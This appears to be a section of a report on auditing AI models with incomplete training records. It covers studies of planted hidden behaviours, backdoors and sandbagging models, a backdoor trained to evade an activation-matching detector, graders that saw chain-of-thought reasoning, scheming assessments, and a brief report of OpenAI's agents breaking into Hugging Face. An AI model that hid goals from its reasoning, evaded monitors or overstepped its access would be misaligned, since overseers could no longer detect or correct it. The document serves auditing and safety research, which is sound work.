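Five methods that read or change the models' activations had limited benefit. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but made little difference on demonstration-trained models with the same training. On models with the stricter training, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

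One reason is that the investigator used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When a tool did work, it usually suggested a question to ask. For example, chat alone rarely exposed the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. But when that model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how it treated people from different companies. With the milder training against confession, this succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one.

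An examiner also needs to know how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The benchmark doesn't measure this, because every model had a hidden behaviour, the investigator knew that it was looking for one, and wrong guesses weren't penalised. If an examiner sent the base model's maker a list of ten suspected behaviours, at least nine would usually be wrong.

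A search that finds nothing is weak evidence too. Suppose the examiner starts with a 10% suspicion that the base model hides a behaviour of this kind. If the search would find such a behaviour 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the suspicion only to about 8%. Investigators stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that more capable ones may use the tools better.

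### Planted and natural behaviours

These success rates may be too high or too low for real audits, depending on how planted behaviours differ from those that arise in normal development. Some differences make planted behaviours easier to find. Researchers usually produce them with a short round of training on one subject, which leaves traces throughout the model. A behaviour that arises from trillions of tokens of mixed text, or from a flawed reward, may be spread more thinly. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their models easier to audit.

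Other differences make planted behaviours harder to find. Developers who accidentally produce a flattering model don't normally train it to deny that it flatters, so the fault is likely to appear in ordinary answers. Chat alone reliably identified the AuditBench models that flattered users, sought emotional bonds or promoted themselves. In 60 of 64 runs, it also identified the model that withholds information to protect animals. An accidental fault in the letter-writing assistant, such as a habit of understating side effects, would probably be similarly easy to find if the examiner reads enough letters with side effects in mind.

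A dishonest maker could train its model against confession more thoroughly than Sheshadri and colleagues did and mix the harmful examples into a large amount of ordinary material. The 22.2% for the hardest group may therefore be optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods produces models most like future ones, and they recommend testing auditing tools on all of them. An examiner can likewise quote the range of results for the closest kind of model instead of a single average.

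Earlier experiments with human auditors and other planted behaviours also gave mixed results. In one that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In another, auditors who could only chat with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint

An examiner who has the model from before the training in question can ask a narrower question, namely what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the answer is often easy to read. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each position j they computed the average difference

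δⱼ = average of ( h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ )

where h stands for the activations. They then translated δⱼ into the words it most resembles, and also added it to the activations of the fine-tuned model while it answered unrelated questions.

For a model fine-tuned on invented facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a text about baking. The web texts were unrelated to cakes. The method worked even on a model that had acquired a preference for cats through distillation on lists of numbers.

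Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An automated investigator given the test results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning leaves traces in the models because they overfit to data in which every example shares a theme. Mixing ordinary text into that data removed most of the traces, so a developer could remove much of this evidence, deliberately or not.

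For the letter-writing assistant, the examiner can compare the base model with the finished product. The differences should relate to letters, appointments and medical advice. If they also involved a particular brand of medicine, the examiner would have reason to ask whether the company had declared all its training data. This check would complement replaying the fine-tuning because it doesn't depend on the company's account of its settings.

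Some developers publish the pretrained model alongside the version they fine-tuned for chat, so an examiner can compare the two to isolate the effects of fine-tuning. The pretrained model itself has no earlier version to compare with. If only the fine-tuned model is available, the examiner can't tell at which stage a behaviour arrived and has to guess what to look for.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) replaces the missing checkpoint with another public model. This stand-in is fine-tuned until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the stand-in learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The examiner then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and examines the prompts on which their activations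 still differ most.

One of the researchers' test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects, and the Harry Potter group came first, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that triggers the behaviour. They then trained the model to keep its activations close to the stand-in's. In the most evasive version, the group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor fired in only 13% of the cases where it should have. They tried this evasion on only one backdoor, and it may work better on others.

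The method also picked out multiple-choice questions for a model that deliberately answers them badly unless it receives a password. It worked much less well on a DeepSeek model tested for political censorship, where neither of the two relevant groups of prompts reached the top ten. The method is also weak against triggers made of arbitrary characters, since no ordinary prompt resembles them. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers had placed a few of the prompt groups close to the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

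A stand-in is also a poorer reference than an earlier checkpoint of the audited model. Two developers may teach their models to refuse different requests, and the comparison cannot reliably separate these ordinary differences from tampering. It could also miss a backdoor that both models share. If a few hundred poisoned pages are enough for models of any size, the same pages could affect models from several developers who collect the same parts of the web. The examiner can lower this risk by choosing a stand-in with published training data, such as one of the OLMo models, and searching that data for suspicious repeated phrases.

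## Auditing a developer's incomplete internal records

So far the examiner has had only the base model's weights and a short report on its training. The examiner would learn much more from the developer's internal files, but probably not everything. Even the largest developers sometimes discover late what happened in their own training runs, and they don't show all their records to the outsiders they invite.

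### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers and auditors read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model plans to break a rule. The text is good evidence only if training has not taught the model what to write there. In reinforcement learning, another language model, called the grader, often scores the model's work, and the score counts toward the reward. If the grader sees the reasoning as well as the answer and lowers the score for an alarming remark, training may teach the model to leave out such remarks without changing what it does.

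In 2026 OpenAI found that graders had mistakenly seen the models' reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It had built a system that detects this error automatically and ran it on past training runs, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit to which OpenAI had shown an early draft of its findings. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the error affected 1.5% of trajectories. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning and the answer. Redwood could not tell whether the 1.5% referred to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it.

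Anthropic had already reported the same kind of error on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the reward function had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate fault had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been visible, apparently because Anthropic had not told its staff clearly whether to avoid this.

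In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training, because the models were quite willing to describe bad intentions in their reasoning and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard on the problem. OpenAI's scan then found the exposed episodes. Well-informed outsiders had drawn the wrong conclusion about the models' training history from the finished models and from what they had heard.

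A simple check of the records could have found the larger fault much earlier. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, 100 samples have a more than 99.9% chance of including an affected one. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance is 78%, and 200 samples would raise it to 95%. For the fault that affected less than 0.01% of episodes, 100 samples would have at most a 1% chance of including an affected one. The person reading the samples also has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and Redwood suspects that poor communication may have been part of the problem at Anthropic.

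In another check, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading, the developer takes a recorded episode, changes only the reasoning, and reruns the reward function. If the score changes by more than it does between repeated runs on the same text, the reward depends on the reasoning. Redwood guesses that noticing the fault should have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks. It calls this speculation because it doesn't know how Anthropic organises the work.

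Both checks need the recorded episodes and a working copy of the reward function, so a developer that deletes the answers from its reinforcement learning when a run ends could not do either afterwards. An examiner who relies on a scan like OpenAI's should also ask how many faults it misses, which the developer could measure by planting known faults in a copy of the records.

### What OpenAI's evidence excludes

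OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected how far people can rely on the models' reasoning. It based this mainly on two findings. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a published measure of how much a model's reasoning reveals to a reader stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure. A rerun is the best of these tests because it shows what the model would have been like without the mistake. The examiner could similarly fine-tune fresh copies of the base model on the company's listed letters. OpenAI did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so outsiders have to rely on the indirect evidence for that model.

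Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. The reviewer wrote that the evidence against serious damage was moderately strong and removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had raised about the affected models. The evidence rules out a large effect on the scores, which had been plausible beforehand, but not a small, specific one.

In the review's hypothetical example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a dangerous goal of its own in 0.1% of the exposed trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those. That would be one or two in every 100,000 trajectories overall (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). Over a long run, the model might stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and the measure OpenAI used, stayed the same.

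The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the mistake had suppressed remarks like these. Even if it had, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be a less complete record, because developers might have missed a sign that something was wrong with the model. Later models trained on its outputs could also inherit the problem.

The review also tried to calculate how large a hidden effect could be. OpenAI had compared a grader that saw the reasoning with one that didn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both saw only the answer but had slightly different instructions. If such graders disagree with each other on, say, 3% of trajectories, nobody would notice an extra 1% of disagreement that came from seeing the reasoning. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The upper limit is then

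1.5% exposed × 1% with a changed score × 10 trillion tokens = 1.5 billion tokens

The reviewer had to guess the size of the training run because OpenAI treats it as commercially sensitive, and called it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's report. The run's size was limited, but the limit is not reassuring because it may be more training than researchers used in almost any published experiment on how quickly rewards change a model's reasoning.

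OpenAI addressed part of this difficulty by training models while deliberately letting graders see the reasoning. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to graders than any released model had. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It asked for similar experiments on rare remarks about goals, because these might respond to training at a different speed.

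A more precise comparison of the graders would also help. The reviewer suggests reporting the average difference between scores with and without the reasoning, as a fraction of the normal spread of scores. If this fraction were 0.0001 and the error had exposed ten million trajectories, then by the reviewer's rough rule the effect would be about the same as training on 1,000 trajectories scored on the reasoning alone. The rule assumes that effects add up in proportion, and the reviewer concedes that the developers' teams probably know much more about this.

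Another gap in these models' histories may matter more than the accidental grading. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood Research expects that effects on the earlier models' reasoning will be very hard to find in retrospect. Repeating one stage of training can't detect such an effect if the starting checkpoint already contains it.

### Three ways of treating missing facts

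The first draft of OpenAI's report left out crucial information. When the reviewer asked about it, OpenAI staff added answers to all of the reviewer's most important questions. Other questions remained unanswered. For example, OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario of the suppressed remarks was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

The reviewer's verdict therefore depends on what a reader assumes about the facts that are still missing:

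| Treatment of a missing fact | Verdict on OpenAI's case |
|---|---|
| Assume that it supports OpenAI's conclusion | Very reasonable; the effect was probably minimal |
| Give no weight to claims without published evidence | Somewhat weaker, because OpenAI says in several places that something is fine without showing why |
| Assume that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade | Not convincing; OpenAI would have to share more |

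The reviewer's own conclusion comes closest to the middle row.

Suppose the maker of the base model tells the examiner that it searched its pretraining data for medical records and removed what it found, but doesn't show the search or the results. An examiner who assumed the best would certify that the base model contains no medical records, while one who gave the statement no weight would certify nothing about pretraining. An examiner who assumed the worst would suspect that the search was careless or that the maker didn't remove everything it found.

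The third assumption is too harsh if the developer never kept the results, and fairer if it has them and could show them in confidence. Since an outside auditor often can't tell which is the case, the middle assumption seems the best default, with the other two as a check. If all three lead to the same conclusion, the missing fact doesn't matter for that claim; otherwise, the auditor knows which fact to ask for. The reviewer of OpenAI's evidence could have asked for the size of the run and a large sample of the exposed transcripts.

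How much a gap matters also depends on which claims rest on the missing evidence. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's own account of its models' risks did not rely much on the models' reasoning, so the exposure of 8% of episodes weakened that account less than readers might assume from the figure.

### Why the finished model may not be enough

Outside testers usually see a model only around the time of its release. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. It found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk than those models, according to its *Scheming research*.

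In the same month, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argued that testing final checkpoints will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend and conceals this from them. A model's tendency to scheme might be visible halfway through training but not at the end, even though the model still has it, so tests of intermediate checkpoints could find something that tests of the finished model would miss. Apollo is very uncertain how likely this is but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Late testing is also difficult because a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research (2026) gave this in May as a reason to allow outside evaluators deeper access.

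Apollo divides the assessment of a training run into three kinds of work. Tests of intermediate checkpoints need no training data, since the developer can run the evaluator's tests itself or let the evaluator send prompts to each checkpoint. Data inspections cover the fine-tuning sets, the reinforcement learning tasks and the recorded answers, and can show whether a worrying behaviour appeared during training, where the reward may have strengthened it. In a process review, the developer hands over a log of what staff noticed during the run and what they did about it.

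Such a log can change the meaning of all the other data. Each time staff see something they don't like, they may add examples or go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. Each step can be reasonable, but together they train the model to stop showing the warning sign. The same could happen if the company reworked the letter-writing assistant's sample letters after every failed test until the assistant passed. The pass would then mean less than it appears to, and an auditor could learn why only from the log.

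An obvious objection is that this access would expose some of developers' most valuable secrets. Apollo answers that some of this information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk, so an evaluator can study it on the developer's own machines while the developer limits how much leaves them. That limit wouldn't protect a clever algorithm, which can be described in a sentence, so there the developer must rely on confidentiality agreements. Developers could also start by giving access to an old training run, or to the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

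A harder problem, which Apollo admits, is that nobody has yet seen a scheming model outside experiments, so it is unclear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo also plans to run such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers that they need them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work with its internal systems as assessors. OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

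Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit, because it starts from stated claims. A team of six is to spend four months assessing whether the evidence supports these, as quoted by thezvi, a newsletter on AI by Zvi Mowshowitz:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control by their developers.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
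3. The models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI used them internally.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These claims need different evidence. The first is about training history, and to confirm it for a whole model, Apollo would have to know what every stage of training rewarded. The second is about behaviour under tested conditions. The third depends on how complete OpenAI's logs of internal use are. The fourth depends partly on whether training has shaped the models' reasoning, so the accidental grading is directly relevant.

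For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of how staff intervened in training, monitoring systems, and researchers who could explain them. Apollo can also see results from reinforcement learning, with the reasoning and rewards where available, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If Apollo can also run the graders, it should be able to do the check Redwood described, which is to change the recorded reasoning and see whether the score changes.

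Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or reveal intellectual property. It chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo's team works on OpenAI's computers and must keep a record of formal conversations, according to the news site Infobae.

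Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining claims. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, each report will include the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

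Earlier outside evaluations gave the developer more control. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, stated in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. A reader of such a report can't tell whether the developer had a limitation removed. Under Apollo's terms, the reader will at least learn that something is missing and which conclusion it weakens, even if the report cannot include it.

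The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

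Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's pledge. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after the pledge.

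Assessors would also need time to use any extra access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher wrote afterwards that those agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, Mother Jones reported. Apollo has four months, but the records of a large training run are still far too long for six people to read.

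### The dispute over scope

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly in early December that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Infobae reported that outside experts told TechCrunch this would prevent Apollo from judging credibly whether OpenAI's systems act as their makers intend.

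Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. According to Chen, the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and Apollo can ask for more. OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

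Both descriptions could be true. The part in dispute is a reinforcement learning run, which Chen confirmed is OpenAI's largest ever by computing power. A run of that size could take up all of Apollo's four months, even though it is only one stage in training one model.

Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Apollo could perhaps conclude that this run did not reward subversion, but it could not say the same of the model's earlier training or of other models. The third claim, about internal use, seems to depend least on this run, because the evidence for it is in logs OpenAI made after training. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, called the access insufficient for what Apollo has to verify and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

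Neither side publicly named an access request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI refused anything or Apollo was objecting to an opening offer. A dated list of requests and replies would largely settle this, and Apollo could include it in its reports without revealing anything confidential. The talks were still going on in early December, and nobody had announced a date for Apollo's final report.

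### What the maker's files would allow

The base model's developer is much smaller than OpenAI, but an auditor with access to its internal records would find similar gaps. Suppose the developer shares its records under a confidentiality agreement. It has a file-by-file list for 97% of its 6-trillion-token pretraining mix, but it wiped the server that held the list for the other 3%. It kept the fine-tuning data and the checkpoint from just before fine-tuning, but it refuses to show how it defined the rewards in reinforcement learning.

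The 3% limits what the missing data could have done. Say the maker claims that less than 10% of the mix was in languages other than English, and the examiner finds that these make up 4% of the listed part. Even if the missing part contained no English at all, the total would be

0.97 × 4% + 3% ≈ 7%

The claim therefore holds even under the worst-case assumption, so the examiner can certify it without the lost list. The same limit cannot support the claim about medical records, because the missing 3% could hold hundreds of millions of letters.

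The saved checkpoint lets the maker repeat the fine-tuning. Suppose the examiner searches the 50,000 fine-tuning conversations and finds 300 copied from a clinic's inbox. This disproves the claim for the released model, but the maker can run the fine-tuning again without those conversations and release the result. It could also repeat the original fine-tuning several times to see how much the outcome varies by chance, then check whether the 300 conversations made a larger difference than that. The new model would still have been trained on whatever was in the pretraining data.

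Some questions would stay open, and the examiner could list each one with the reason and the claims it affects:

| Open question | Why it is open | Claims it affects |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the unlisted 3% of the pretraining data? | The maker wiped the server | Any claim that a text was absent |
| What did reinforcement learning reward? | The maker withheld the definitions | Any claim that training did not encourage a fault, such as inventing drug doses |
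| How many fine-tuned versions did the maker discard, and why? | Nobody kept notes | The maker's own test scores |

The developer could still answer the second question if it changes its mind, so the auditor should date the list and update it if that happens. The other two questions will probably stay open for as long as the model is in use. The auditor can still certify the claim about languages. But if open questions affected most of the claims the developer wanted certified, it might be better for the auditor to give no overall conclusion, as accountants sometimes do.

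## How other fields audit an unverifiable starting position

An accountant auditing a new client faces a milder form of the examiner's problem. The year's accounts start from the stock, debts and cash that the company held on the first day, which the accountant wasn't there to check. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits by professionals who follow set standards. Those standards would need a rule for starting positions that the auditor couldn't check. Accountants, makers of medical devices, banks and nuclear inspectors have each had to write such a rule.

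### Opening balances

International Standard on Auditing 510 applies to an auditor's first year with a client. National regulators publish their own editions, and the Irish one is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 510* (2026). It defines opening balances as the balances that exist at the start of the period, which carry over the effects of earlier years. The auditor has to find out whether they contain errors that materially affect this year's accounts, meaning errors large enough to matter to people who use them. The work has three parts:

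1. The auditor reads last year's accounts and the previous auditor's report.
2. The auditor checks that the company carried last year's closing figures forward correctly, used suitable accounting policies and applied them consistently.
3. The auditor gathers evidence about the balances themselves from the previous auditor's working papers, from this year's audit work or from special tests.

The previous auditor's working papers are the easiest source of evidence for the opening position, if the new auditor can get them. Irish rules require a departing auditor to share them, but Indian rules forbid it, according to BCAJ's *Significance of Auditing Opening Balances*. A new auditor in India therefore has to rebuild the opening position from the client's records and the signed accounts.

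Auditors can check some opening balances against transactions in the following months. If customers owed the company money on 1 January and paid it in February, the debt was probably real. Opening stock is harder to check, because a count in December reveals little about what was on the shelves in January. IAASA suggests counting the stock now and working backwards, testing how the company valued the opening stock, or checking whether the profit margin looks plausible.

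Suppose a company reports the figures in the middle column below, in thousands of euros. The new auditor counted the closing stock but never saw the opening stock. The last column shows the correct figures if the opening stock was really worth 150.

| | Reported | If opening stock was 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | 150 |
| Purchases | 900 | 900 |
| Closing stock | 250 | 250 |
| Cost of goods sold (opening stock + purchases − closing stock) | 850 | 800 |
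| Sales | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Gross profit | 350 | 400 |

An error of 50 in the opening stock changes the year's profit by 50 in the opposite direction. It doesn't change the year-end balance sheet, because the auditor counted the closing stock.

An auditor who started work on 30 June may be able to remove the doubt. Suppose a count that day finds stock worth 225, and the records show that since January the company has bought goods for 450 and sold goods that cost 430. The opening stock would then have been 225 + 430 − 450 = 205, close to the reported 200. This works only if the auditor can rely on the records of purchases and sales.

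Even if the doubt remains, the auditor can verify the second year's profit, because that year starts from the 250 that the auditor counted. The second year's accounts normally include the first year's profit for comparison, so the auditor may have to mention the doubt once more. By the third year, the unverified figure has usually dropped out of the accounts.

### Three kinds of modified opinion

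International Standard on Auditing 705 tells the auditor what to write when evidence is missing or the accounts are wrong. The version that South Africa's audit regulator publishes, IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, reduces the choice to two questions:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
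| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion approves the accounts "except for" a stated matter. An adverse opinion rejects them, and a disclaimer gives no opinion. An effect is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, if it could involve a substantial part of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand them.

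The auditor would probably issue a qualified opinion because of the unverified stock. Where the law allows, the auditor can split the opinion, approving the balance sheet and qualifying only the profit and cash flows. If the possible error were pervasive to the profit, the auditor would disclaim an opinion on the profit but could still approve the balance sheet.

IRBA also requires the report to explain why the evidence was missing. Auditors may not introduce a qualification with "subject to", which is too weak under the standard. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not approve any individual item in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer.

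The procedure also depends on what caused the gap, such as a fire that destroyed the records, an auditor arriving too late to observe an inventory count, or the client's managers refusing access. If managers refuse, the auditor must ask them to reconsider, inform the board and look for other evidence. If that fails and the possible errors are both material and pervasive, the auditor should resign where possible and otherwise disclaim an opinion. A refusal may also lead the auditor to reassess the risk of fraud.

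The maker of the base model has the missing information, so the company with the letter-writing assistant isn't refusing to provide it. The standard describes a similar case, in which the client's accounts must include its share of another firm's results and the auditor can't get enough information about that firm. It classes this as a circumstance of the audit, which weakens the opinion as much as a refusal would but doesn't put the client under suspicion.

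### Where the comparison with a trained model fails

These rules work because accountants know how an opening balance affects later figures. Nobody has an equivalent formula for training data. If the base model trained on a leaked archive of discharge letters, the examiner can't calculate which of the assistant's answers that changes or by how much.

Model audits also have no equivalent of a fresh inventory count, which lets a financial auditor establish what is in the warehouse in December without knowing what was there in January. A hash can identify a model's weights but not what they learned. The assistant's tenth version will therefore have the same gap as its first if the company keeps the same base model. The effects of early data may fade, as Souly and colleagues' German backdoor did, but an examiner can't name the version in which they end, whereas an accountant can name the year.

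The amount of undocumented training data is a poor guide to how much that data affected the model. In a financial audit, unverified stock can't distort the profit by more than the stock could plausibly be worth, so the auditor can often call the effect confined. But a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a model, so an examiner with a list of 99% of the training data can't assume that the other 1% had a minor effect on behaviour.

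In extremely rare cases, IRBA requires an auditor to disclaim an opinion despite having enough evidence about each uncertainty, because the uncertainties may interact and their combined effect could be too large to judge. Trained models are routinely in this position, since the data, the order of the training stages and the rewards all act on the same weights.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

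An audit of accounts is meant to give reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor does enough work to state the conclusion positively, for example that the accounts present the company's position fairly. A review takes less work, mostly questioning managers and comparing figures, and gives limited assurance. The accountant states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to light to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

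The assurance level is separate from the scope. An auditor who can't verify the opening stock still gives reasonable assurance, with an exception for the affected figures, rather than switching to limited assurance for the whole company. An examiner who has repeated every step of the assistant's fine-tuning could likewise make a positive statement about that stage. An examiner who has only tested the weights could state at most that the tests found no sign of medical records in the base model's pretraining data, and should add how often such tests miss such records.

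### Software of unknown provenance

Medical device makers often build on software they didn't write, such as an operating system. IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance. It covers generally available software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A downloaded base model seems to fit this category.

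The standard doesn't require the device maker to reconstruct the missing history. It sets duties that the maker can carry out without it, and they become stricter as the harm from a failure grows:

- The maker states what the component must do, how well, and what hardware and software it needs.
- It records the component's name, supplier and exact version.
- It checks the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could lead to a dangerous situation.
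- For software that could contribute to death or serious injury, it identifies where the component has to be kept separate from the rest of the system to control the risk.

The company could apply this to its assistant even if a program that drafts letters doesn't count as a medical device. One requirement might be that no letter contains a drug dose missing from the patient's record. A separate, conventional program could compare every name and dose in a draft with the record and block the letter if they differ. That program would catch a wrong dose whether it came from bad pretraining data, a backdoor or chance.

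The company can contain only the failures it thinks of. That is a bigger problem with a language model, which can write almost anything, than with an operating system, which has a defined set of functions. A program that checks doses would pass a letter that subtly discourages a patient from seeking a second opinion. The check for known faults also depends on the supplier publishing those faults, and the base model's short report may list none.

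In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked makers of AI-enabled medical devices built on a pretrained model to specify the pretraining dataset and explain how they obtained the model. A company that downloaded a base model with poorly documented training could say where it got the model but could not specify the dataset.

In its older guidance on off-the-shelf software, the FDA expects device makers to audit how the supplier developed any software intended for high-risk uses. If that is impossible and a serious hazard remains after the maker's precautions, the software may be unsuitable for the device. Under that approach, a company that can't see a model's training data has to show that its precautions are good enough without it. This is easier for a model that drafts letters for a doctor to read and sign than for one that sets the rate of an insulin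 pump.

### Models that a bank buys but can't inspect

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and they buy many of these models from vendors who keep the code and data secret. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

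Under the guidance, the usual principles still apply even when a bank doesn't receive a vendor's code, data or method. The bank should try to understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance. Where it can't examine the theory behind a model, it can compare the model with others or use tools that show which inputs drive the results. It should also keep comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and document and justify any changes made to suit its own business.

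Suppose a bank uses a vendor's model that predicts 2% of its 5,000 borrowers will default within a year. The bank expects about 100 defaults but sees 160. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance alone would rarely move the number by more than 20. Even without access to the vendor's data, the bank could correct the predictions, lend less on the basis of the model or replace it. A recession might also explain the gap, so the bank would have to check whether other lenders saw a similar rise in defaults.

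This method depends on outcomes that are clear without anyone having to judge them, such as whether a borrower repays. Nobody automatically learns whether a letter misled a patient. Outcomes also reveal only faults that have already occurred. Two ideas in the guidance would still help medical practices. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, it should warn those affected and limit or closely monitor the model's use. Banks should also consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same data or assumptions. Otherwise, a practice that bought three products built on the same base model could see them all make the same error and take their agreement as independent confirmation.

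The US guidance on models that a buyer can't inspect currently excludes generative AI, including language models such as those behind a bank's chatbot, because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks must decide for themselves how to control it. The agencies plan to ask for information on the subject, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note from the consultancy CRA.

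### South Africa's nuclear declaration

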